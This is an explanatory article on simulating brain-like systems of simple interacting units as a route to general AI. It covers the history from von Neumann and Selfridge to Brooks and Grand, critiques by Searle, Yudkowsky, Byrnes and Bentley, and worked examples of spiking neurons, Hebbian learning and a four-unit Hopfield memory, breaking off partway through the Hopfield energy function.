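# Agent-based simulation of brain-like systems as a route to artificial general intelligence

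## What is the idea, and what was it an alternative to?

Agent-based simulation of brain-like systems is an approach to artificial intelligence in which researchers program many simple parts, let them run in parallel and exchange signals as neurons do, and look for intelligence in the behaviour of the whole. The long-range goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Mathematicians, psychologists, biologists and roboticists arrived at versions of the approach between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. Many of them were reacting against the dominant school of AI research, whose members wrote knowledge and rules of reasoning directly into their programs.

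An ant trail is an example. In many species, an ant that has found food leaves a scent as it walks home, and other ants tend to follow the scent. If two paths join the nest to the food and one is half as long as the other, the first ants choose between them at random. Those that take the short path return sooner, so it gathers scent sooner, and the next ants favour it and add more. Meanwhile, scent on the long path evaporates. Soon most ants take the short path, although no ant has compared the two.

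A programmer can reproduce this with a few lines of code for each ant. The simulated ant is the **unit**, the smallest interacting part of the simulation. In other models the unit is a neuron, a brain region, a small process or a more elaborate creature. The unit's **update rule** determines its next state from its current state and the signals it receives. Here the state is the ant's position and whether it is carrying food, and the signals are the scent levels just ahead. At a fork with scent level *a* on the left and *b* on the right, the rule might send the ant left with probability *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). With three times as much scent on the left, nine ants in ten go left. Squaring the scent levels turns a small early lead into a large one. If the probability were simply proportional to the scent, three ants in four would go left and the lead would stay the same.

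An **agent-based simulation** is a computer model made up of many such units, each following its own local rule. The programmer observes their joint behaviour but does not program it. **Emergence** is the appearance in a whole system of a pattern or ability that no unit's rule specifies. The ants' preference for the short path is emergent because nothing in their program refers to length.

The principle has practical uses. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) describes ant colony optimization as a variant of swarm intelligence, in which agents act as a group without central control, and mentions its use in scheduling projects with limited resources. Supporters of the AGI proposal make a much larger assumption, that thought arises from neurons roughly as the trail arises from the ants. They therefore expect that a programmer who gets the units and their connections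 right will get thinking as well.

### Symbolic AI and the physical symbol system hypothesis

The rival school was symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them with rules that people write. Its best-known product was the expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules. An expert system for car repair might contain this one:

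*IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.*

The rule is right much of the time, but it fails when a car has a full battery and corroded terminals. Little current gets through, so the lights are dim and the engine doesn't start, and the program wrongly recommends charging the battery. An engineer can add conditions about clean terminals and loose earth cables, but only after someone has met or thought of each case. This may be tolerable in a narrow field. Expert systems did sell, and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) calls them perhaps the first commercially successful type of AI application. But a program that has to cope with any situation would need a list of exceptions with no obvious end.

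That difficulty might only have meant that nobody had written enough rules yet, and researchers had reasons to persist. Psychologists shared the outlook. According to Rogers and McClelland (2014), research on cognition from the late 1950s through the 1970s largely treated the mind as a discrete symbol processor, similar to a serial digital computer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, had also built programs that worked. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic. Their General Problem Solver compared the current situation with a goal, found a difference between them and looked for an operation that would reduce it.

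Newell and Simon (1975) made the general case for symbols in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. In the lecture, published in 1976, they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

Newell and Simon define symbols as physical patterns that combine into larger structures, called expressions. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. Among other conditions, a symbol may designate any expression, and expressions persist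 until something changes them. Newell and Simon acknowledged that such a system strongly resembles any general-purpose computer.

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence, the human mind included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, could be organized further to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is close to what people now mean by AGI. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, a short general law that sets the terms for detailed work, and said that it could be false.

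A simulated brain does not automatically refute Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, because the computer running the simulation is itself a symbol system. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau later argued that if any signal counts as a symbol, down to the ones and zeros in memory, only a dualist or some other kind of mystic would deny that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence. But Newell and Simon intended a stronger claim. They wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the familiar point that a universal machine can carry out any specified computation, because it concerns the architecture of the intelligent system itself.

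The disagreement is mostly about whether a mind needs symbols and at what level they occur. Symbolic researchers expected a working mind to contain something like tokens for "battery" and "flat", and they wrote such tokens in by hand. Researchers who worked from the bottom up expected the tokens, if there were any, to emerge from the activity of units that don't individually represent such things. If someone built a mind from simulated neurons and then found symbols inside it, Newell and Simon would be right that a mind needs symbols, but that would not support writing rules by hand.

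### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is John von Neumann's theory of automata. Von Neumann, a mathematician, wanted a theory that covered computers and nervous systems alike, and he asked what logical organization would let a machine reproduce itself. He first pictured a machine afloat on a lake among loose parts. It would read a description of itself from a tape, gather the parts, build a copy and then copy the tape. Exact rules for all this movement were hard to write and taught little about organization, so he took up a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam and replaced the lake with a grid. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, sets out the result. An infinite plane consists of square cells, each in one of 29 states, and all the cells update together in discrete steps:

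*next state of a cell = f(its own state, the states of its four neighbours)*

The function *f* is the same everywhere. A grid of this kind is a cellular automaton, and von Neumann showed that a suitable starting pattern on it would construct a copy of itself. This gave later researchers an exact update rule and a proof that a purely local rule can support something as elaborate as reproduction. He also designed the starting pattern, organ by organ, so he expected the copying. According to Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, the machine was first implemented in 1994, some forty years after he designed it, using an extended version of the rule.

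In *Pandemonium*, Oliver Selfridge (1959) applied parallel parts to perception, proposing a model for recognizing patterns when nobody can specify the problem adequately in advance, as with a typewriter that takes dictation. The parts, which he called demons, have four levels. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons perform calculations on it, such as detecting an upright stroke or a closed loop in a printed letter. Each cognitive demon stands for one possible answer, weighs the results that bear on it and produces a "shriek", in effect a number. The decision demon selects the loudest shriek. Given an R, the demon for P would respond to the stroke and the loop, but the demon for R would also respond to the slanting leg and so be louder.

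Selfridge had two reasons for using parallel processing. It is often the more natural way to handle data, and a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine in which every part immediately affects every other. This matters for learning because a system that improves itself must be able to change one part without breaking the rest. He did not suggest that the model could learn to type merely from hearing speech. Pandemonium still had a single decision-maker at the top, though one with no knowledge of letters.

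Other researchers were building networks of model neurons, an approach called connectionism. It went quiet during the 1970s and returned in force in 1986 with two volumes on parallel distributed processing by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines. People are far better at picking out objects in a natural scene, understanding language and making plans, even though they are neither quicker nor more precise. The classic answer from AI was that machines lacked the right software, but the group doubted it.

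Their alternative stored knowledge in connection weights instead of explicit rules, as Gureckis explains in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a draft textbook chapter. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another unit. In a network that diagnosed cars, the link between dim headlights and a flat battery would be spread over many weights, most of which would also encode other knowledge. Training on a few examples of corroded terminals would shift those weights slightly, and no engineer would have to write an exception. Modern deep learning descends from this work.

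Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, also from 1986, had a wider scope but much less technical detail. Minsky, who had helped to found the field of AI in the 1950s, described the mind as many small processes, or agents, none of which is intelligent alone. For example, a child's agent for building towers works by switching on other agents that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. He also described how different kinds of parts might form a hierarchy, compete and settle their conflicts across all of mental life. The book is a set of short essays, and no working program came with it. Minsky's agents could also use symbols, so he does not belong wholly to either camp.

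Christopher Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded a field based on the bottom-up method. Langton (1986) had already argued that life could emerge from artificial molecules interacting in a cellular automaton. In September 1987 he brought 160 researchers to Los Alamos for the first workshop on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour through systems built from simple interacting parts, in software, robots or chemistry. According to his report the following spring, the most lifelike demonstrations all had fairly simple entities, local rules, and no rule for the behaviour of the whole. Top-down models tended to look rigid. As with the car-repair rule, but on a larger scale, their designers had to capture in global rules every result of the interactions below, and he thought this was probably impossible in the general case.

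The workshop's best-known exhibit was Craig Reynolds's flock of simulated birds, or "boids". Each boid was instructed only to watch for obstacles, avoid bumping into its neighbours and not stray too far from them. Nobody had scripted what happened in one trial, when the flock divided to pass a pillar and one boid hit it, fluttered for a moment and then struggled along behind. But the workshop provided little evidence for a route to intelligence. Simulating a flock convincingly is far from simulating a mind, and participants judged the exhibits only by whether they recognized life when they saw it, showing their approval with applause.

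Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a similar principle to robots that worked in real rooms. Earlier robots typically built an internal model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided the system into parallel "activity producers", with no central system. Each one sensed and acted on the world directly and was only loosely connected to the others. One of his robots, Herbert, wandered the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans. About fifteen simple behaviours produced this apparently purposeful activity, and the robot kept no sensor information for longer than two seconds.

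In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the von Neumann architecture, the standard design of computers, had shaped the symbolic school's models of thought, while intelligence in biological systems is completely different. His robots showed that a machine can behave usefully in an untidy building without a central model. However, he was aiming for roughly the competence of insects, and a robot's ability to collect cans is little evidence of whether the same method could reach language or mathematics.

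These people shared the view that a designer should specify the parts and their interactions but leave much of the resulting behaviour unspecified. They did not form one movement, however. Von Neumann's cells never learn, whereas learning is the main purpose of a connectionist network, and Brooks rejected the kind of central component that Selfridge's design included. Steve Grand, the designer of the 1996 computer game *Creatures*, later developed their shared view into an argument for simulating brain-like systems.

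### What the idea is often confused with

**Agent-based models of societies** use the same technique for a different purpose, to explain a market, an epidemic or an election. Their units are people, households or firms. Holme and Tsvetkova trace such simulations back almost to the first programmable computers. Researchers don't expect the simulated society to think, and the units may even be symbolic programs. For example, Kathleen Carley and colleagues used Newell's Soar, a symbolic architecture for general-purpose AI, to model an organization whose agents search a warehouse for the components of incoming orders. A researcher can therefore use the technique without holding any particular view about how intelligence arises.

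**Whole brain emulation** is a simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Its builders would need measurements of that brain, and they would succeed only if the copy behaved like the original. A brain-like system doesn't have to match any particular brain, so its designer can borrow a few principles from neuroscience, invent the wiring, and count the result as a success if it is intelligent in a way that no animal is. People probably confuse the two projects because they share tools, especially simulated neurons.

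**Software agents built on language models** share little with the idea except the word "agent". A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a software agent of this kind lets the model take actions, such as searching the web or running code, in pursuit of a user's goal. Here "agent" means the whole product, while in an agent-based simulation it means one of the parts. The word was already used loosely in the 1990s, when, as Srinivasa and Deshmukh recall, software engineers applied it to a program component with a persistent state and its own thread of execution.

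Developers can also connect many language-model agents and watch what the group does. This is an agent-based simulation by the definition above, and the group may well show emergent behaviour. But each agent can already write essays and computer programs on its own, so the group's intelligence would not be evidence that intelligence can arise from simple parts. For that question, the relevant units would be the artificial neurons inside each model.

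## Why simulate a brain-like system instead of programming intelligence directly?

Simulating a brain-like system is an indirect way to build an intelligent machine. The programmer has to write and run thousands or millions of units, gives up direct control over what they do together, and may get nothing useful. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think programming intelligence directly cannot succeed. Their reasons vary in strength, and some support a different project from the one the supporters had in mind.

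### The brain as a working example

The simplest reason is that human brains already produce intelligence this way. A brain consists of tens of billions of neurons, each responding to the signals it receives, and no neuron holds the plan for a sentence or a journey. In a 2002 Salon interview, *The emotional machine*, Grand described the brain as having working parts "none of which are in charge". On Phantasia, the website of his current project, he objects to the common description of the brain as the body's command centre. A command centre needs someone in command. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out about a similar picture of consciousness, a little person inside the head would need another little person inside his own head, and so on without end. The series can stop only if parts that understand nothing individually produce decisions together.

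Grand also gave a practical version of the argument in *Steve Grand*, an interview by Norm Nason (2007). He said that there may be many ways to make an intelligent machine but almost infinitely many ways to make a stupid one, so it is sensible to start the search from the brain, the only known general-purpose intelligent machine.

The brain proves that parallel units can be intelligent without a central program, but its existence doesn't show which of its features matter. Neurons have elaborate chemistry and wiring that evolution shaped, and they sit in a body that spends years growing up among other people. A simulation that copies only the neurons' pulses may leave out something important. Grand accepts this. He told Salon that AI had split into two camps. One thought the digital computer was the clever machine, and the other thought the neuron was, and expected enough neurons in a bucket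 to become intelligent. He thought both were wrong.

In *Acuitas Diary #90 (November 2025)* (2025), the developer of Acuitas, a program that interprets simple stories, reviews Grand's book *Creation* and objects to its point about central control, because people do seem to have a controller. Psychologists call it executive function, a kind of planning centre that tracks a person's goals and directs activity towards them. A network of neurons might do this, even though no single neuron does. If so, the brain is evidence that a controller can consist of simple parts, and a designer who includes one is still following the biological example.

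### Cases that nobody foresaw

Nobody can list every exception to a rule in advance, as the car-repair example showed. Grand makes a related argument in a passage that the Acuitas developer quotes. He writes that top-down control "leads to complexity explosions" because the information a master controller needs grows exponentially with the number of components. For example, if each component can be on or off, *n* components have 2ⁿ possible joint states. Ten components have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion, too many for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

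But a controller rarely needs that much detail. The Acuitas developer replies that lower controllers can handle the details and pass summaries upward. Suppose the thirty components form ten groups of three, and each group reports only "working" or "not working". The controller then faces 1,024 combinations again. This weakens Grand's claim considerably, but the designer still has to foresee what the summaries should report, and may leave out something that later matters.

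Grand's remedy is to simulate the causes of a behaviour and let the behaviour follow. *The Brain in the Machine*, a profile of Grand published by How We Get To Next, gives an example from Grandroids, his later simulation of animals. A conventional programmer might have an animal urinate a set time after drinking. Grand instead simulates the body producing waste, which leads to a signal in the animal's brain. If the animal drinks twice as much as usual, the simulated bladder fills sooner, whereas the timer will be wrong unless the programmer thought of that case.

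The general lesson Dennett drew from such designs was "Always model more than you think you need." In a comment that Nason reproduces, he says that Grand modelled about two levels deeper than most AI researchers would have advised, and that the extra detail was worthwhile because it produced realistic side effects.

The modelling has to stop somewhere, and at that point the system again depends on the designer's foresight. When a creature in Grand's game *Creatures* "sees" a carrot, its "food" neuron receives a signal, but the creature receives no image. Grand told Nason that bypassing perception in this way avoids 99.9% of the problems. It also means that Grand, not the creature, decided that food was a category and that carrots belonged to it. He later built a robot, Lucy, partly because a designer can fake the laws of physics in a simulation but not in the real world. By 2007 Lucy could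 sometimes recognize bananas.

If programmers can't list every case in advance, that is a good reason to prefer learning to handwritten rules, but a much weaker reason to simulate neurons, hormones or genes. A program can learn from examples without resembling a brain. An email filter, for instance, can learn to detect spam by counting the words in messages that people have already sorted.

### Grand's real things made of simulated parts

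Grand's most original argument is that a program can produce a creature's behaviour without containing rules for that behaviour. "Nothing inside the computer program knows what it is to be a creature," he told Salon. He had programmed the rules for being a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene, and the creature's behaviour came from a large network of these parts. He told Nason that he starts out as a programmer and becomes a biologist as early as possible. Because the computer follows instructions one after another, he first makes it imitate a machine whose parts all work at once. He then designs by arranging simulated objects and adjusting their properties.

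The philosophical part of *Creation* rests on a distinction between a simulation of a thing and a real thing made of simulated parts. A blog post on the book, *can life evolve in simulated worlds* (2008), argues that a simulated atom is never a real atom, however accurate the program. But if simulated atoms cluster into larger structures, those structures may have a claim to be real, and the claim is more persuasive for proteins and cells. The post asks how a cell would "know" that its atoms were simulated.

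Suppose a simulated pet cowers whenever the player raises a hand because a line of code specifies that response. A second pet has no code for cowering, but it has simulated nerve cells, and earlier blows have changed the connections between them so that it now retreats at the sight of the hand. In Grand's view, the first program only depicts fear. He told Nason that classical AI produced something closer to "a portrait than a person". The second program contains something that serves part of fear's function, because it arose from the animal's past and can affect whatever the animal does next.

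This rests on Grand's belief that a living thing is a pattern. A human body constantly replaces its atoms, so what persists over decades must be their arrangement. *Inevitable Life*, an artist's notes on Grand's work, quotes a line from *Creation*: "Life is not made of atoms, it is merely built out of them." If the arrangement is what matters, the same arrangement might exist in a computer.

Whether simulated intelligence would be real intelligence depends on what kind of thing intelligence is. Silverman and Bullock (2004) point out that "artificial" can mean a man-made example of something natural, such as artificial light, which is real light, or a fake, such as an artificial flower. Simulated gold is fake because gold is a particular material. But someone who adds 17 and 25 on a simulated abacus has really added them, and gets 42. Grand's argument depends on intelligence being like addition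 rather than like gold.

For life, the answer is less clear. Olson (1997), in *Computer-Generated Life*, asks where a computer-generated organism would be and what it would consist of. He rejects the idea that it could be pure information, and concludes that anyone who claims to have created one must mean that programming has brought some of the computer's hardware to life. It is strange to call a memory chip alive, but much less strange to call hardware intelligent, since people are used to the idea that hardware adds or plays chess.

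### Searle's simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that a simulated mind could be a real one. He remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese, and uses a rule book to assemble answers from Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program cannot be enough for understanding.

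Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is close to the proposal here. He replaced the rule book with a system of water pipes whose valves the man turns. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in the speaker's brain. The system still gives the right answers, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of neurons firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

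Grand partly agrees. He told Nason that reproducing an intelligent system's outward behaviour is futile if you ignore its internal structure. But he pointed out that real neurons don't individually understand Chinese either, although together they can. He thought that if physical neurons can collectively be conscious, so can simulated ones.

His distinction also suggests an answer to the storm example. Simulated rain makes simulated ground wet, in whatever sense the simulation gives to "wet", but it can't wet the programmer because it produces no actual water. Much of what a mind produces, however, can be used outside the simulation. A translation or a chess move from a simulated brain is as usable as one from a real brain, just as a shopkeeper can rely on a sum from the simulated abacus.

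This argument is enough to defend the route to AGI, because AGI concerns what a system can learn and do, and Searle allowed that the man in the Chinese room could give perfect answers. It does not establish machine consciousness, because it assumes that only the pattern of signals matters, which is the point in dispute. The Acuitas developer accepts Grand's argument for life and even for intelligence but rejects it for consciousness, arguing that consciousness is an experience and might require some physical feature of brains, such as their electric fields. Grand did not claim that his own creatures were conscious, and he told Salon that they had no imagination and could not think ahead.

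### Yudkowsky on emergence and copying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, attacked the bottom-up programme as an engineering plan. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) he argued that people use "emergence" as though it explained something, when it conveys only that a whole has parts. His test was to delete the word, or replace it with "magic", and see whether anything is lost. In a short article about his work, Grand writes that living things are what "emerge" when enough of the right components come together in the right configurations. That sentence is just as informative with "magically appear" in place of "emerge", since neither version identifies the right components or configurations.

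Yudkowsky accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. The ants' preference for the shorter path meets that condition, because anyone who knows how the ants choose a path and how fast their scent evaporates can predict that most of them will probably end up on the shorter one, and can also predict what would happen if the scent never faded. "Thought emerges from neurons" allows no such prediction. His criticism of the word is right, but it leaves open whether someone could build a mind from neurons without being able to explain how thought arises from them.

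*Artificial Addition* (2007) addresses this question with a parable about a society that has electronic calculators but no theory of arithmetic. Its engineers store facts one at a time, such as that seven plus six is thirteen, and find that the list never ends. Some experts want the machine to learn sums from text, while others want to evolve an adder, make arithmetic emerge from the bottom up, or copy the neurons of a person who can add. A reader who understands addition can see that they are all avoiding the real task, which is to find out what addition is. Once the engineers know that, they can build a small circuit that adds any two numbers.

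In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance of how a system works cannot be what makes it work. He also said that someone who knows only that birds fly will have trouble building a flying machine, and needs the concept of lift. Even if someone built a mind without understanding it, they would have no grounds for expecting it to behave well.

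A builder can understand the parts and the process of growth without understanding the product. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes a circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in 1996. His procedure tested many candidate circuits on telling two tones apart, kept the better ones, and varied and recombined them. The result used just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the job. Thompson understood logic gates and selection, but he could not fully explain the circuit.

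The same example also shows a drawback of not designing a system directly. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the chip, possibly including electromagnetic effects between components, and it behaved differently on nominally identical chips. An engineer who had designed it on paper would have known what it depended on.

Biologists have gone further with copying. The smallest synthetic cell, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, according to *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on what simulated evolution lacked. When its makers announced it in 2016, they did not know what 149 of those genes did, but the cell lived and divided. So people can build a working system without knowing what almost a third of its parts do. But the cell's makers had started from a living bacterium and could test whether it survived without a given gene, and nobody has an equivalent starting point for a mind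 in software.

Today's language models are the most prominent example of the reply. Their developers know exactly how the artificial neuron and the training procedure work, but they understand the trained network much less well. Yudkowsky's parable has therefore turned out to be a poor prediction of what people can build without understanding it. His warning about behaviour still holds, because developers can train a network successfully without knowing what it will do in new circumstances.

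The reply also depends on a frequent measure of success, which much brain-like simulation lacks. Breeding, circuit evolution and network training all provide one, so the builder can keep what works. A person who wires up simulated neurons by hand, and expects intelligence only once the whole is complete, has no such measure. Grand told How We Get To Next that in bottom-up AI "all the juicy stuff starts to happen at the end." He also said that people barely have a clue about the brain's basic operating principles. The combination is a serious problem because a project with the wrong principles could look much like one with the right principles for years. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed the difficulty of reasoning from parts to whole into a general argument about complex systems.

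Grand also defends simulation as a way to learn. He told How We Get To Next that artificial life uses computer models to gain insight into the principles of biology. This answers the charge that he is avoiding the problem of understanding, but it also makes the simulation a research method, whose success would depend on whether anyone came to understand brains better.

### Byrnes on copying what the brain computes

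Byrnes takes a position between Grand's and Yudkowsky's. He thinks that much of the brain may remain inscrutable, but that this matters little for building AGI. In his view, the builder should work out what useful thing a circuit does and write ordinary code that does the same.

His favourite example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach. A book on neuroscience that Byrnes quotes reports that researchers have mapped all its connections and studied it for decades, yet still cannot fully explain how it works. (He notes that he has not checked the book's references.) The purpose of the circuit is nevertheless simple, because it produces an oscillation. A programmer who needs one can write

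*output at time t = sin(2π × frequency × t)*

and ignore the neurons. This would be a poor replacement in a lobster, whose stomach may need the rhythm to change with conditions in ways that the formula omits. But an AGI has no need of a lobster's stomach.

Byrnes is most confident that we can understand the neocortex, the large folded outer layer of the human brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model, and uses the model to choose actions that bring reward. He argues that if a circuit there helps with this job, there should be an intelligible reason why. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks inborn reactions are located. An instinct might have been useful in 500 situations that our ancestors met and harmful in another 499. It would survive because it helped on balance, and its purpose would have no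 simple explanation.

He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident, or it might help the worm survive something that happens once in five generations, and a complete account would have to determine which. A researcher studying human intelligence has a known target, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent a tool, and can ignore whatever doesn't contribute to it.

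The argument is convincing for an oscillator. It is harder to apply to face recognition, because there is no short, useful description of how a pattern of light relates to a friend's name. Byrnes can reply that the neocortex learns such things, so the programmer only has to write the learning procedure. That avoids the endless list of exceptions that made the car-repair program fail. But the finished system would contain much that nobody wrote, so its builders would understand how it learned better than what it had learned. The plan also depends on the neocortex being roughly as uniform as Byrnes believes. He calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries.

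Grand is closer to this position than his simulated chemistry suggests. He told Nason that he looks for the simplest computational structures that can produce lifelike richness, and he wanted brain researchers to abstract principles from the details. In practice, he and Byrnes disagree about when to stop simulating. Byrnes would replace a circuit with a few lines of code once he knew its function, whereas Grand would keep the neurons because he expects them to have effects that the designer has not thought of. Byrnes's method needs less computation and is easier to check, but it depends on judging correctly what is useful. Grand's can preserve a function that nobody has noticed, if he happened to simulate the parts responsible for it.

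### Bentley on evolutionary history

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that a designer can create a brain like ours directly. Asked when machines might reach human-level intelligence, he answered that the human brain is the result of several billion years of evolution, at every scale from molecules upward, through unimaginable numbers of generations, environments and predators. He said an artificial brain would need a very similar history to resemble ours. Without it, the machine might be clever, but its intelligence would not necessarily resemble human intelligence.

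The claim is weaker for researchers than for a blind search like evolution, because researchers can study a working brain and may not need to repeat the steps that produced it. The human genome also has only about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list every connection in a brain with tens of billions of neurons, so the genes must instead provide a procedure for growing a brain that learns. A programmer might find another procedure that works, but even a short one could be very hard to find.

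Language models are further evidence against a strict reading of Bentley's claim. They have no ancestors that fled from predators, but after learning from text that people wrote, they can discuss most of what people discuss. Bentley's claim is only about resemblance, however. An AGI has to match the range of human abilities, but it need not share our fears or sense of humour. Byrnes similarly separates the neocortex from the complex social instincts that humans evolved in the discussion below his own essay, and thinks a builder could reach AGI without understanding those instincts.

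Repeating evolutionary history would take more than mutation and selection. *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* argues that evolution in computers kept finding clever solutions, but in worlds too simple to keep favoring cleverness. If that is correct, the programmer would have to simulate predators, food and a changing landscape over a vast number of generations, in enough detail that new abilities kept giving an advantage. This would be a much larger undertaking than simulating a brain.

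## How do many simple units together remember, choose and solve problems?

Anyone who builds a brain-like system has to choose its units. Researchers have built working systems from neurons, from brain regions that each contain many millions of neurons, and from small processes that each do one job in solving a problem. Some of these systems are small enough to follow by hand.

### A neuron that adds up its input

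A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, and when it reaches a certain level the neuron sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A spiking neuron model keeps this behaviour and leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. The simplest widely used version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the membrane as a store of electric charge with a slow leak. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, derives its equation from the laws of electric circuits:

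*τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI*

Here *u* is the voltage at time *t*, and *du/dt* is its rate of change. Without input, *u* returns to the resting voltage, *u₀*. *I* is the input current and *R* is the membrane's electrical resistance, so a steady current would eventually raise the voltage above rest by *RI*. The time constant *τ* sets how fast the voltage responds. It equals *R* multiplied by the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and is about 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron.

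The model also has a threshold, *ϑ*. When the voltage *u* reaches *ϑ*, the model records a spike and immediately resets *u* to a lower value. A computer simulates this in short time steps of length *Δt*. At each step, it adds *(Δt/τ)* × *(−(u − u₀) + RI)* to *u* and then checks whether *u* has reached *ϑ*.

Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, *τ* is 10 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest after each spike. If a steady current makes *RI* equal to 14 millivolts, the voltage levels off just below the threshold and the neuron never spikes. If *RI* is 20 millivolts, the voltage reaches the threshold after about 14 milliseconds, and the neuron spikes roughly 70 times a second.

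Because of the leak, the timing of inputs matters as well as their size. Two brief inputs that each raise the voltage by 10 millivolts will cause a spike if they arrive together. If the second arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, less than 4 millivolts of the first remain, so the total stays below 14 millivolts and there is no spike.

The model does not describe the shape of a spike. *Neuronal Dynamics* explains that a given neuron's spikes all look roughly the same, so their shape can't carry information. Large spiking simulations apply updates of this kind to enormous numbers of units. A single unit loses nearly all trace of an input within a few tens of milliseconds, so any lasting memory has to be in the connections.

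### Hebb's learning rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. A common mathematical version is

*Δwᵢⱼ = η sᵢ sⱼ*

The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and *Δwᵢⱼ* is the change in that weight. The units' states, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, are each +1 if the unit is active and −1 if it is not. The learning rate *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the change. The weight rises when the two units are in the same state and falls when they are in different states, although Hebb's own proposal covered only the strengthening.

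The rule is local, like the update rules of the ants and the cellular automaton. It depends only on the two units at either end of the connection, yet it can store the pattern that the whole network is in.

### A memory made of four units

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network of simple units can act as a memory. He asked whether useful computation might arise spontaneously among many simple neurons, as magnetism arises among many atoms. He wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it. His example was the reference for a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should find it from "Wannier" and the year, and an ideal one should cope with the misspelling "Vannier".

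Hopfield simplified the neuron further. He assumed that neurons often convey information by their average firing rate, in which case a modeller can ignore individual spikes. The rate climbs from zero to a maximum as the input grows, and he replaced this curve with a switch, so that each unit is either on or off. He mostly wrote the two states as 1 and 0, but he also gave a version with +1 and −1, which is easier to work by hand. The input to unit *i* is

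*hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ*

where *Σⱼ* means the sum over all the other units *j*. The unit becomes +1 if *hᵢ* is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its state if *hᵢ* is zero. Units update one at a time, in random order.

A network of four units can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the weights start at zero and *η* is 1, applying Hebb's rule once gives each pair of units a weight equal to the product of their states. Units 1 and 3 are both +1, so their weight is +1. Units 1 and 2 differ, so their weight is −1. No unit connects to itself.

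Now flip the second unit, which gives (+1, +1, +1, −1). The weights to unit 2 from units 1, 3 and 4 are −1, −1 and +1, so its input is

*h₂ = (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3*

The input is negative, so unit 2 becomes −1, which restores the pattern. The network would have restored it whichever unit had updated first, because the inputs to units 1, 3 and 4 are +1, +1 and −1, which match those units' existing states.

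Hopfield explained why this works by defining a quantity that he compared to the energy of a physical system. It has nothing to do with the computer's use of electricity. For each pair of units, multiply the weight by both states, add up the results for all the pairs, and reverse the sign:

*E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ*, counting each pair once

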